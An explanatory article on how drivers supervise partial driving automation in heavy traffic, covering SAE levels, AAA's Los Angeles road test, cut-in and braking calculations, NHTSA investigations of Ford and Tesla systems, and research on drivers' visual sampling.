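# How drivers watch traffic and driving automation, and when to switch it off in heavy traffic

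## What is the driver's job when the car controls speed and steering?

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for a sustained period. In most cars that have it, the automation holds a speed, keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead and steers along the lane. The person behind the wheel is still the driver and must keep watching, but the job is now mostly to monitor the automation and decide whether to let it continue.

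A commuter joins a crowded motorway with nothing switched on, then sets adaptive cruise control (ACC) to 100 km/h. ACC holds that speed on an open road and slows to keep her chosen gap behind another vehicle, while she steers. A few kilometres on, she adds lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car at or near the middle of its lane. ACC and lane centring together make up partial automation. When the queue ahead slows to walking pace, the two functions can, in many cars, brake the car to a stop and move off again, which is often called traffic jam assist. According to AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a road test by the American motoring association, some versions work only at low speed, commonly up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and others work up to motorway speed.

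Partial automation can be hands-on or hands-off. In a hands-on car, the driver keeps hold of the wheel, and typically a torque sensor in the steering checks for this. If the sensor detects nothing, the car alerts the driver and eventually shuts the automation down. In a hands-off car, the driver can let go of the wheel on roads the manufacturer has mapped. Ford tells owners of its hands-free system, BlueCruise, to let go only inside a "Blue Zone" and to keep their eyes on the road throughout. Nold (2023), presenting the system for Ford in Europe, described a gaze monitor that alerts drivers who look elsewhere. Sensors in the cabin or wheel that check whether the driver is paying attention are called driver monitoring systems.

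A few cars have conditional automation, which means they drive themselves in set conditions, typically a slow motorway jam. The driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that she must resume control. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system this year and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same.

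### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5, based on how the driving is divided between the person and the system. The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The examples below come from PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart for the public.

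| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | ACC or lane centring |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | ACC and lane centring together |
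| 3, conditional automation | System | System | The person in the driver's seat, on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Local driverless taxi |
| 5, full automation | System, everywhere | System | System | None yet in ordinary use |

Emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only briefly. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, since it holds a speed regardless of what is in front. The most important distinction for the commuter is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, she is driving, in PAVE's words, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

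The level depends on which feature is in use at that moment. Her car was at Level 0 on the slip road, at Level 1 with ACC alone and at Level 2 once she added lane centring. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could establish a level conclusively, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the human. A driver's bad behaviour therefore does not change a feature's level. A driver who stops watching the road with ACC on is neglecting the job but is still the driver.

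Manufacturers and analysts label a newer class of product "Level 2+" or "L2++". In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe cars of this kind that handle lane choice and junctions all the way to a chosen destination, and they write that such a car performs the entire driving task while a human supervises. SAE International's rules exclude fractional levels, and under its definitions a person who must watch the road and respond to what the system misses is doing part of the driving task, even if she rarely touches the controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez still give her much the same job as the SAE standard does, which is to watch the road, understand what the car is doing, and be ready to take control instantly.

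### Two things to watch

The driver's job is to supervise, which means monitoring the driving environment, monitoring how well the automation performs, and acting on what they notice. SAE International defines the two kinds of monitoring separately.

Watching the environment means watching the vehicle ahead and the ones beyond it, the adjacent lanes, and the road itself, including merges, roadworks and worn markings. The commuter has to do this even though the car has sensors, because Level 1 and Level 2 features can recognise and respond to only some kinds of object and event. The standard does not require drivers to look at the road continuously. Drivers without automation look at it intermittently while they read signs or tune the radio, and SAE International counts that as monitoring as long as they see enough to drive competently.

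Watching the automation comes down to three questions. Is it on? What has it detected? What is it about to do?

Drivers can partly answer the first two questions by looking at the dashboard. Slides that a carmaker filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, show one scheme. While ACC is active, its symbol and the set speed are both green. When the driver overrides it, the symbol stays green and the speed turns grey. On standby, the symbol is grey and the speed has a line through it. A small vehicle icon appears when the system detects a vehicle ahead, and disappears during an override. Tesla shows a blue steering-wheel icon when steering is active and draws the lane edges in blue when the cameras have detected them. A driver has to look away from the traffic to read these small differences in colour.

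To answer the third question, the driver has to rely largely on her knowledge of the system. If the van ahead moves out of the lane, adaptive cruise control (ACC) will accelerate towards the set speed. On a bend, ACC may lose track of the vehicle in front. SAE International gives a driver who notices this and brakes as one example of supervision.

The driver also needs some idea of the system's operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for: type of road, speed, weather, time of day, traffic and lane markings. Ford lists reasons why BlueCruise may switch off, including a lane that is too narrow or too wide, a merge or split, missing markings and roadworks. A driver who knows the list can anticipate that the system may switch off when she sees the first traffic cones. Level 3 features must operate only within their domain and must not start outside it. The standard doesn't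 require this of Level 2 features, so the driver must decide whether the system suits the conditions.

At Level 2, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association. At Level 3, the car must alert the driver when it needs help and then keep driving for at least several seconds, so she needs only what SAE International calls receptivity. SAE distinguishes receptivity from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having kept watch on it. Even when a Level 2 system does give a warning, the driver may miss it. AAA's test drivers found that the icons and sounds announcing a deactivation could go unnoticed, particularly when the driver was looking at the road, as she is required to do.

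### The driver's choices and controls

At any moment the commuter can leave the system on, adjust it, override it or switch it off.

Adjusting means lowering the set speed or lengthening the gap. In a queue, a lower set speed may change nothing at first because the vehicle ahead already sets the pace, but it limits how fast the car will accelerate when space opens up. A longer gap gives the driver more time to react, but other drivers may move into it. AAA's team ran four of its five test cars at the closest setting because this had happened too often with longer settings in trial drives around Los Angeles. The team did not measure this effect and relied on its impression from those drives, but most people who have used ACC in dense traffic will recognise the trade-off.

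An override briefly overrules the automation without necessarily switching it off. Disengagement is the switch from automated to manual control, whether the driver or the system begins it. It is part of the takeover, the process by which the driver regains control, from her first input until the situation is stable. Whether the driver's input overrides the automation or disengages it depends on the control she uses and the make of car.

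The brake pedal is the most predictable way to switch the automation off. In the Mustang Mach-E, tapping it cancels both cruise control and BlueCruise (Ford, 2021). According to Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, the pedal also cancels cruise control and Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring.

The effect of steering varies more between systems. According to Nold, turning the wheel overrides Ford's system, while braking cancels it. In Tesla's cars, even a slight turning force cancels Autosteer, according to Tesla's *Model Y Owner's Manual*. According to an older Model 3 manual, when the driver cancels Autosteer by steering, cruise control stays on until she brakes. If she swerves around debris into an emptier lane, she therefore goes from Level 2 to Level 1, perhaps without meaning to. She is now steering by hand, but the car still controls its own speed and will speed up if the new lane is clear.

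Pressing the accelerator usually overrides the car's speed control temporarily. A Tesla exceeds the set speed while the driver presses the pedal and returns to it when she lets go. Tesla warns that, with Autosteer on, the car will not brake for detected obstacles while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, so a driver who presses it to close a gap is also responsible for braking. If a Mach-E has followed another car to a halt and stood for more than 30 seconds, it stays put until the driver presses the accelerator or a button.

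Pressing a button ends the automation but doesn't apply the brakes, so it suits a planned handover better than an emergency. In the Mach-E, cancelling cruise control keeps the set speed in memory, while switching the system off erases both the speed and the gap setting. If the commuter cancels at 100 km/h, drives through a jam by hand and then presses resume, the car takes 100 km/h as its target again. In a Tesla, rolling the right-hand scroll wheel changes the set speed, and pressing it cancels cruise control. Manuals change between model years and software versions, so a driver has to learn what the controls do in the car she is in.

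### Measuring the gap

Much of the watching involves judging the space ahead, which three quantities describe. Suppose the commuter is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 m behind a van travelling at 15 m/s, so she is closing on it at 5 m/s.

- Time headway is the gap divided by her own speed: 20 ÷ 20 = 1 second.
- Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed: 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds.
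- Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, the inverse of TTC: 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 per second.

Headway describes how exposed she is to anything the van might do. If the van were also travelling at 20 m/s, her headway would still be 1 second, but there would be no TTC because she would not be closing on it. TTC describes a conflict that has already begun. It assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so it overestimates the time left whenever the vehicle ahead is braking. If the van brakes at 3 m/s² and she does nothing, contact comes after about 2.3 seconds instead of 4.

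Looming is the measure closest to what the driver sees. At 0.25 per second, the van's image is growing at a rate of a quarter of its size each second. At the same closing speed with 10 m left, looming has doubled to 0.5 per second and TTC has halved to 2 seconds. The image grows slowly for most of an approach and quickly at the end.

Other drivers' lane changes can suddenly alter all three. In a cut-in, a vehicle moves from another lane into the gap ahead. If the commuter is travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m in front of her, her headway is 1.5 seconds. A car that moves in 10 m ahead cuts it to 0.5 seconds, and if that car is 3 m/s slower than hers, TTC starts at 3.3 seconds. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped one. If the van moves out and reveals a stationary car 60 m away, she will reach it in 3 seconds at her present speed, and the van may have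 kept both her and her car's sensors from seeing it clearly until then.

### Heavy traffic

For a driver supervising automation, traffic is heavy when gaps are short, speeds change often and many vehicles change lanes. This describes both a crawling jam and a packed motorway moving at 100 km/h, but a mistake on the motorway can be much more serious. At 5 m/s, a driver has 4 seconds before reaching a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead, as in the example above, but at 30 m/s the driver has only two-thirds of a second. AAA's five test cars averaged 21 mph (34 km/h) on the Los Angeles freeways, nearer the slow end of this range, and their drivers still had to step in about once every eleven minutes.

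## What goes wrong with driving automation in heavy traffic?

In AAA's road test in Los Angeles, the most common problem was a poor response when another vehicle cut in, followed by poor lane centring and then failure to move off again after a stop. The test traffic was mostly slow, though, and some of the worst failures happen at speed. Evidence of cars not braking for a stationary vehicle, or losing track of the vehicle ahead in glare or dust, comes mainly from NHTSA's defect investigations.

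### AAA's test in Los Angeles

Over five weekdays in October 2024, AAA staff drove five cars on freeways in greater Los Angeles, choosing routes and times likely to be congested. Three cars had hands-on systems (a Honda Accord, a Mazda CX-30 and a Volkswagen Atlas) and two had hands-off systems (a Ford F-150 and a Lexus RX). The cars drove the same routes at the same time, usually in the third lane from the left, with at least one other vehicle between them. Drivers swapped cars between sessions because people differ in what they will tolerate. They left the automation on as long as they thought it was safe. When it did something badly, they pressed a button on a touch screen and dictated what had happened, and the team later checked each event against video and pedal data.

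The cars covered 1,708 miles (2,749 km) in 80.9 hours, at an average of 21 mph. The drivers logged 533 "notable events". AAA's *Active Driving Assistance* (2025), the press release for the test, defines these as situations that the researcher driving thought the system handled inadequately. The drivers intervened in 451 of them by braking, steering or accelerating, an average of once every 10.8 minutes. The press release's headline says they intervened roughly every nine minutes, but that is the interval between notable events.

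The totals below come from AAA's fact sheet on the test, *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), and the split between the two kinds of car comes from the full report.

| What went wrong | Events | Driver intervened | Average time between events | Hands-on cars | Hands-off cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a cut-in | 199 | 179 (90%) | 24 min | 153 | 46 |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 (73%) | 32 min | 121 | 30 |
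| No restart after a stop | 71 | 71 (100%) | 68 min | 70 | 1 |
| Lane centring, ACC or both switched off | 57 | 55 (96%) | 85 min | 47 | 10 |
| Too little braking for traffic ahead | 43 | 30 (70%) | 113 min | 37 | 6 |
| Other | 12 | 6 (50%) | 405 min | 9 | 3 |
| All | 533 | 451 (85%) | 9 min | 437 | 96 |

The hands-on cars had a notable event every 6.7 minutes and the hands-off cars every 20.1 minutes. The Mazda accounts for part of this threefold difference, with 218 of the 437 hands-on events, including 60 of the 71 failures to restart. The other two hands-on cars had an event about every 9 minutes, still more than twice as often as the two hands-off cars.

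The hands-off cars also prompted their drivers to put their hands back on the wheel 126 times in 32 hours, or about once every 15 minutes. The table omits these prompts, which AAA excluded because ACC and lane centring kept working. The prompts typically came without an explanation, but often occurred where lane markings were worn or hard to see, or on bends at higher speed. Although the hands-off systems made far fewer mistakes, their drivers had to do something about every 9 minutes if none of the prompts coincided with an intervention, compared with about every 8 minutes for hands-on drivers.

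The test leaves many questions open because it covered only five models in one region, in daytime, over one week. The hands-off cars ran only on roads that their makers had mapped and approved. The people marking events were trained staff who had been told to look for them, so an ordinary driver might notice fewer events or put up with more of them.

The failure rate is also unknown. Drivers could press a button to praise the system, but AAA published neither a count of those presses nor the total number of cut-ins, so the 199 poor responses could be most of the cut-ins or a small fraction of them. Nobody drove the same routes by hand for comparison, and some of these cut-ins would have forced any driver to brake hard. The test is good evidence of how often an attentive driver will want to step in and why, but much weaker evidence of how likely a crash is.

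### Why cut-ins are hard

ACC typically matches its speed to one vehicle that the software has assigned to the car's own lane. This is difficult when another car is moving into the lane, because it is partly in both lanes as it crosses the line. If the software reacts early, it will brake for every vehicle that wanders near the line, but if it waits until the vehicle is clearly in the lane, much of the gap will be gone. A human driver can often predict the move from an indicator, a turned front wheel, or a car running out of room behind a lorry.

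Outsiders can't easily tell which step went wrong in a particular case. A car that brakes late for a vehicle cutting in may have detected it late, or detected it in time but assigned it to the wrong lane. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, compiled thousands of takeovers from ordinary driving, but their data do not show which vehicle a factory system had selected to follow.

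The time available can be very short. Suppose the commuter's car is doing 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) when another car enters 8 m ahead at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and immediately brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop. Her headway is about half a second. TTC is 2.9 seconds at the initial speeds, but because the other car is braking, her car will hit it after 1.4 seconds if hers does not respond.

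Until her car brakes, two things get worse:

- The gap shrinks by the initial closing speed (2.78 m/s) times the delay, plus half of 4 m/s² times the delay squared.
- The closing speed grows by 4 m/s for every second of delay.

Her car then has to bring the closing speed to zero before the gap runs out. It must brake at the other car's 4 m/s² plus the closing speed squared divided by twice the remaining gap.

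| Delay before braking | Gap left | Closing speed | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 − 1.39 − 0.50 = 6.11 m | 2.78 + 2 = 4.78 m/s | 4 + 4.78² ÷ (2 × 6.11) = 5.9 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 8 − 2.78 − 2.00 = 3.22 m | 2.78 + 4 = 6.78 m/s | 4 + 6.78² ÷ (2 × 3.22) = 11.1 m/s² |

Good tyres give roughly 8 to 10 m/s² of deceleration on a dry road, and less in the wet. A delay of half a second therefore calls for hard braking, and a full second makes a collision almost unavoidable unless she can steer around the other car. At 8 m/s², braking has to start within about 0.8 seconds after the car enters. The real limit is shorter, because brakes take time to reach full force and this figure leaves no gap between the bumpers.

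If the other car had cut in without braking, her car would have needed to slow at only 0.6 m/s² if it responded after half a second, or 0.7 m/s² after one second. She could manage that by easing off the accelerator. Most cut-ins are probably more like this, so a system can respond late to dozens of them without consequence, and the driver may conclude that it handles them well.

The calculation also shows why it is risky for a supervising driver to wait and see whether the car will brake. Waiting uses up the second the car needs, and by the time she is sure it has not responded, braking may no longer be enough.

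### The gap setting

AAA advises drivers to choose a following distance that leaves time to react, but its own team set four of the five cars to the closest gap to discourage cut-ins.

Both positions make sense, because a longer gap attracts more cut-ins but makes each one less dangerous. At the same 60 km/h, a headway of 1 second gives the commuter a gap of 16.7 m. If a car 4.5 m long enters the middle of that gap, it ends up about 6 m in front of her. With a headway of 2 seconds, the gap is 33.3 m and the car ends up more than 14 m in front. Suppose the newcomer is doing 50 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² as before, and her own car starts braking one second later. From 14 m, she needs to brake at about 6.4 m/s², which is hard but possible. From 6 m, she would need more than 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do.

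If the cars had kept longer gaps, AAA might have recorded more cut-ins but fewer bad ones. The fifth car, the Lexus, is only weak evidence for this. Its hands-free system is fixed at the second-closest setting, and it had 44 notable events, the fewest of the five cars. But the Ford had only 52 at its closest setting, and the two cars differ in many ways besides the gap.

After a car cuts in, ACC drops back until it has restored the driver's chosen gap, which gives another car room to cut in. Many drivers find this so irritating that they choose a shorter gap, although each cut-in adds only a few seconds to their trip. The cars behind may be affected more, because they have to slow down every time the gap reopens.

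### Slow responses and waves of braking

Traffic can jam with no visible cause when a wave of braking passes back through a line of cars. One driver slows slightly, the next slows a little more, and several cars back somebody stops. Engineers call a line of vehicles string-unstable if disturbances grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next, and string-stable if the disturbances fade.

Wang and Zhou review several older experiments in which ACC did not cure this, even though it measures the gap continuously and does not get distracted. Milanés and Shladover (2014) modelled a production ACC system with a first-order lag, meaning that the car approaches its target response gradually. Gunter and colleagues (2021) fitted models to field data from seven production systems and found all seven string-unstable. Makridis and colleagues (2021) described the OpenACC campaigns, which measured response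 times and following gaps across a range of cars. Shi and Li (2021) and Ye and colleagues (2023) reported that automated vehicles responded more slowly than human drivers and left larger gaps.

A simplified case shows why delay makes the wave grow. The van ahead slows by 5 m/s, and the commuter's ACC copies it exactly, but 1.5 seconds late. In that time the gap shrinks by 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 m. If she has set a 1-second headway, the correct gap at the new speed is only 5 m shorter than before, so her car is now 2.5 m too close. It has to drop below the van's speed for a while to restore the gap, so the driver behind her sees a bigger slowdown than she did. With a 2-second headway, the correct gap would be 10 m shorter, and her car would still have 2.5 m more than it needed.

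In this model the wave grows whenever the response time is longer than the headway. Real controllers also react to closing speed, but a short headway setting still leaves less room for a slow response. If each car slows by 10% more than the car ahead, a dip of 5 km/h becomes one of 13 km/h ten cars later.

Gunter and colleagues' result is now five years old, and 2026 models may behave differently. The result does not show that ACC makes jams worse overall, since human drivers create these waves too.

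More recently, Wang and Zhou compared how fast gaps closed under automation with a model of how people brake. When looming (how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view) was greater than the model predicted, a disengagement was more likely to follow. This is an association, but it fits with drivers stepping in when the car brakes later or more gently than they would.

### Hidden lane markings

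Lane centring depends largely on a camera that finds the painted lines, and in a jam other vehicles hide them. AAA suggests that this may have contributed to the 151 lane-centring events, though it did not test the explanation separately. The explanation is plausible because the broken lines on American freeways are typically about 3 m long with 9 m between them. When the vehicle ahead is 8 m away and there are lorries on both sides, there may be no paint in the camera's view.

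Some systems can then steer by following the vehicle ahead. This works well until that vehicle drifts, or changes lanes and the car follows it.

The events ranged in severity from the car sitting off-centre in its lane to steering out of it towards other vehicles. Drivers let the system continue in about a quarter of the cases, so the total of 151 includes many that were more annoying than dangerous. The hands-off cars had an event every 64 minutes, compared with every 24 minutes for the hands-on cars. A stored map can help when the lane markings are out of view, but AAA's comparison cannot separate the effect of the map from that of better sensors or software.

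### Failing to restart, and switching off unnoticed

The 71 failures to restart were probably the least dangerous events in the test, since the main consequences are a growing gap in front and an impatient driver behind. Many may not have been faults, because some cars, like the Mach-E, are designed to wait for the driver after standing still for a while. AAA counted them because the driver had to act. These events show how closely drivers have to watch their own car even when it is stationary, and how much the experience depends on the model.

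A deactivation is more serious if the driver misses it. AAA recorded 57 deactivations, and its drivers could miss the alerts even though they had studied them before setting off.

A partial deactivation may be especially easy to miss. If lane centring ends while ACC stays on, the car keeps following traffic and braking for it, so it still feels automated. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Pointing one degree off course at 72 km/h, it would cross the line in about 2.4 seconds. At the average speed of AAA's test, the driver would have about 5 seconds, which is one reason a lapse is less risky in slow traffic.

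### Stopped vehicles

A car that follows moving traffic smoothly may not brake for a stationary vehicle, which often surprises drivers. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford's adaptive cruise control uses a camera and radar and is designed to detect both moving and stationary vehicles. But at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, it ignores reports of stationary objects, a choice Ford made because of the risk of false detections at long range. Darkness can limit the system further.

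Driving automation can have trouble detecting stopped vehicles, partly because radar measures how fast each object is approaching. From a car doing 100 km/h, a parked car, a bridge, a road sign and a metal drain cover are all approaching at 100 km/h. A moving vehicle stands out because its speed is different. Radar can also be imprecise about direction. An error of one degree at 100 m shifts an object's apparent position sideways by about 1.7 m, or half a lane, and an error in height can make an overhead sign appear to be on the road. The camera can help to tell these objects apart, but a stopped car at that distance is small in the image and harder to recognize at night.

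If the system waits for a better view of what is ahead, it has less distance left to brake. Stopping from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 96 m, so to avoid an emergency stop, the system has to start braking at roughly the range where its detection is least certain.

The opposite mistake is braking when nothing is in the way, which in dense traffic can lead to a rear-end crash. NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). One inquiry into one make of car is not enough to establish that false braking is a small hazard in general, but if it is, there is less reason for the automation to ignore stationary objects.

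Owners had noticed the limitation in Ford's cars. NHTSA gathered 32 crash reports and 2,004 reports without a crash, covering BlueCruise and Ford's related hands-on system. It found a trend among the reports without a crash: owners alleged that ACC had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. They often said that they had to brake hard themselves or that the separate emergency braking system had intervened. Nobody had verified the complaints individually, and the 2,004 reports include other problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

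A cut-out makes the problem worse. When the van ahead pulls out, ACC loses a clear, moving target and is left with a stopped vehicle that its sensors have never recorded in motion. The software then has less evidence that this vehicle is traffic than if it had tracked it slowing to a halt.

Suppose the van reveals a stationary car 60 m ahead. At 60 km/h, a car that starts braking after one second must decelerate at 3.2 m/s² to stop in time. At 100 km/h it must decelerate at 12 m/s², which is more than its tyres can provide. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, covers two BlueCruise crashes in which the car ahead had swerved away from a stopped vehicle moments before the crash.

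In a crawling jam, the commuter is well below Ford's 62 mph threshold. She is at risk when she reaches the back of the queue, or when fast, dense traffic suddenly stops, and her set speed of 100 km/h is right at the threshold. AAA tested mostly in slow traffic, where its cars would rarely have faced this situation, so the 43 events in which they braked too little are a poor guide to what happens at motorway speed.

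Newer systems are improving, though unevenly. Older ACC systems commonly ignored any object they had not first tracked in motion, whereas Ford's is designed to respond to stationary vehicles below its threshold. Some recent radars measure height as well as direction, which helps distinguish a car from a bridge. A recently issued federal safety standard covers crashes like the two NTSB investigated, in which a car hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark, according to NTSB, but it will not change the cars already on the road.

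Crashes into stationary vehicles continue, and their causes are often unclear at first. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the automation on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

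### Losing the vehicle ahead in poor visibility

Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. This avoids confusing radar echoes but also removes a sensor that works in glare, fog and dust. To compensate, Tesla added software meant to detect when visibility becomes too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA is investigating whether that software works in cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's partial automation for city streets and motorways. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and moved in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of a defect investigation. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this stage, lists nine crashes, one fatal, and estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have the system.

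In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA then learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. A companion NHTSA document, which closed the earlier stage of its investigation, records Tesla's public claim that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

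The investigation has not concluded that there is a defect, and nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are weak evidence of the risk on any one trip. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA does not say how heavy the traffic was in these crashes. But low sun and dust are just as likely on a crowded road, and a short gap gives the driver less time to notice that the car has lost track of the vehicle ahead.

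The agency's latest questions are about that time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. The agency also asks for material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to act.

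## How do drivers watch the traffic and the automation at once?

A driver sees only a small area in fine detail at any moment, so she watches the traffic and the automation by moving her eyes between them. How much she notices depends on how often she looks at each one and how long she looks away from it. Automation steers and works the pedals, which in principle gives her more time to look around. In most of the studies below, drivers spent some of that time looking at screens.

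### How often each thing needs a look

In the 1960s John Senders applied a rule from signal theory to how people monitor instruments. Reconstructing a wave from separate readings takes at least two readings per cycle, so someone tracking a signal that varies at up to W cycles per second (its bandwidth, in hertz) must look at it about 2W times a second.

We can use the rule to add up the commuter's workload, here with invented numbers. Suppose the gap to the van ahead opens and closes over about four seconds, or 0.25 Hz. The traffic in each adjacent lane changes at 0.10 Hz and the dashboard display at 0.05 Hz. In denser traffic everything changes faster, partly because more vehicles change lanes and short gaps close sooner.

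| What she watches | Moderate traffic | Looks needed per second | Dense traffic | Looks needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ahead | 0.25 Hz | 0.5 | 0.40 Hz | 0.8 |
| Left lane | 0.10 Hz | 0.2 | 0.20 Hz | 0.4 |
| Right lane | 0.10 Hz | 0.2 | 0.20 Hz | 0.4 |
| Display | 0.05 Hz | 0.1 | 0.10 Hz | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 1.8 |

In moderate traffic the driver needs an average of one look per second: at the van every 2 seconds, at each adjacent lane every 5 seconds and at the display every 10 seconds. If each look takes half a second, including the eye movement, this fills half her time. In dense traffic she needs 1.8 looks per second, which fill 90% of her time, not counting mirror checks. If each look took 0.6 seconds, those looks would need 1.08 seconds of every second, so she would have to skip some of them.

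Real driving is easier than this in some ways. One look through the windscreen can take in the van and part of the next lane, and brake lights can catch her attention from the edge of her vision. She can see both how big a gap is and how fast it is closing, which in theory halves the number of looks she needs. But the rule assumes that things will keep changing at the rate they have so far, and a sudden cut-in or a deactivation after twenty uneventful minutes doesn't fit that pattern.

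### What people watching dials did

Senders tested the rule in experiments with dials. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe and partly repeat these experiments in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. In the first experiment, five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to the 2W that the rule predicted.

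When Senders used six dials, some of them very slow, people looked at each dial about 0.18 + 0.61W times per second, where W is the dial's frequency in Hz. The fastest dial (0.48 Hz) needed 0.96 looks per second under the 2W rule but got about 0.47, while the slowest (0.03 Hz) needed 0.06 and got about 0.20. People looked too rarely at the fast dials and more often than necessary at the slow ones, perhaps because they kept forgetting where the slow pointers were.

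Only five people took part in each of these experiments, so Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial version with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. They found almost the same relationship. The students responded within half a second to only about half of the threshold crossings, and practice over seven short videos barely helped. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31% of its crossings, compared with an average of at least 47% for each of the others. A mode icon also hardly ever changes, so a driver can check it often and still miss a change.

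The eye tracker also showed that the students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers too. So people don't look at fixed intervals, and a driver who has just seen a short or shrinking gap will probably look back at it sooner. This is a sensible use of limited time, but she first has to notice that the gap is short.

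The position of the dials also affected where the students looked. When the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, how much the students looked at each dial followed its rate of change fairly closely. When the fast dials were at the edges, the students looked at them less and spent more time on slow dials in the middle. In a car, the vehicle ahead is in the center, while the mirrors and the vehicles alongside take more effort to check.

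### Where a supervising driver tends to look

The SEEV model, from the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, combines these influences. It predicts how likely a person is to look somewhere from four things:

- Salience is how much something stands out from its background.
- Effort is how far the eyes or head have to move to see it.
- Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change there, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
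- Value is how much it matters to the person to see what happens there, or how costly it would be to miss it.

In its simplest form, the model is attention = salience − effort + expectancy + value, with a weight on each term. Without measured weights, it gives a rough ranking of what gets attention, not a forecast. The table applies it to the commuter, first driving by hand and then after months of using automation that usually handles the driving well.

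| Where she could look | Driving by hand | After months of good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Central, changes often, costly to miss | Still easy to see, but she expects the car to deal with it |
| Adjacent lanes | More effort, but a cut-in would need her response | Fewer looks, because the car has handled most cut-ins |
| Mirrors | Effortful, useful before changing lane or braking | Easy to neglect while she stays in one lane |
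| Mode icon | Irrelevant | Important, but small and almost always the same |
| Touchscreen or phone | Bright and interesting, but risky | Just as interesting, and now seems less risky |

The driver's own estimates of expectancy and value determine where she looks, and these estimates can stop matching the real risk. If the car has braked properly for the last fifty vehicles, looking at the fifty-first seems less worthwhile, although a mistake would be just as dangerous. This is one reason attention can decline over weeks of use.

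If that account is right, reminders of the system's limits should make drivers pay more attention. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested this in two simulator studies in Munich, in which a total of 45 people drove the same city commute five times with partial automation. The system never reached a limit in one study, but in the other it sometimes announced that it could not continue and switched off four seconds later. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that experiencing these limits helped drivers keep monitoring and adjusted their trust. The result fits the model well, although different people took part in the two studies, so differences between the drivers could explain part of it.

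### How researchers measure watching

Researchers divide the driver's view into areas, such as the road ahead and the mirrors, and record the direction and length of each glance. A glance begins when the eyes move to an area and ends when they leave it. From these records, researchers calculate the share of time the driver spends looking at the road, how often the driver checks the mirrors, and the number of long glances away from the road. Two seconds is a common threshold for a long glance.

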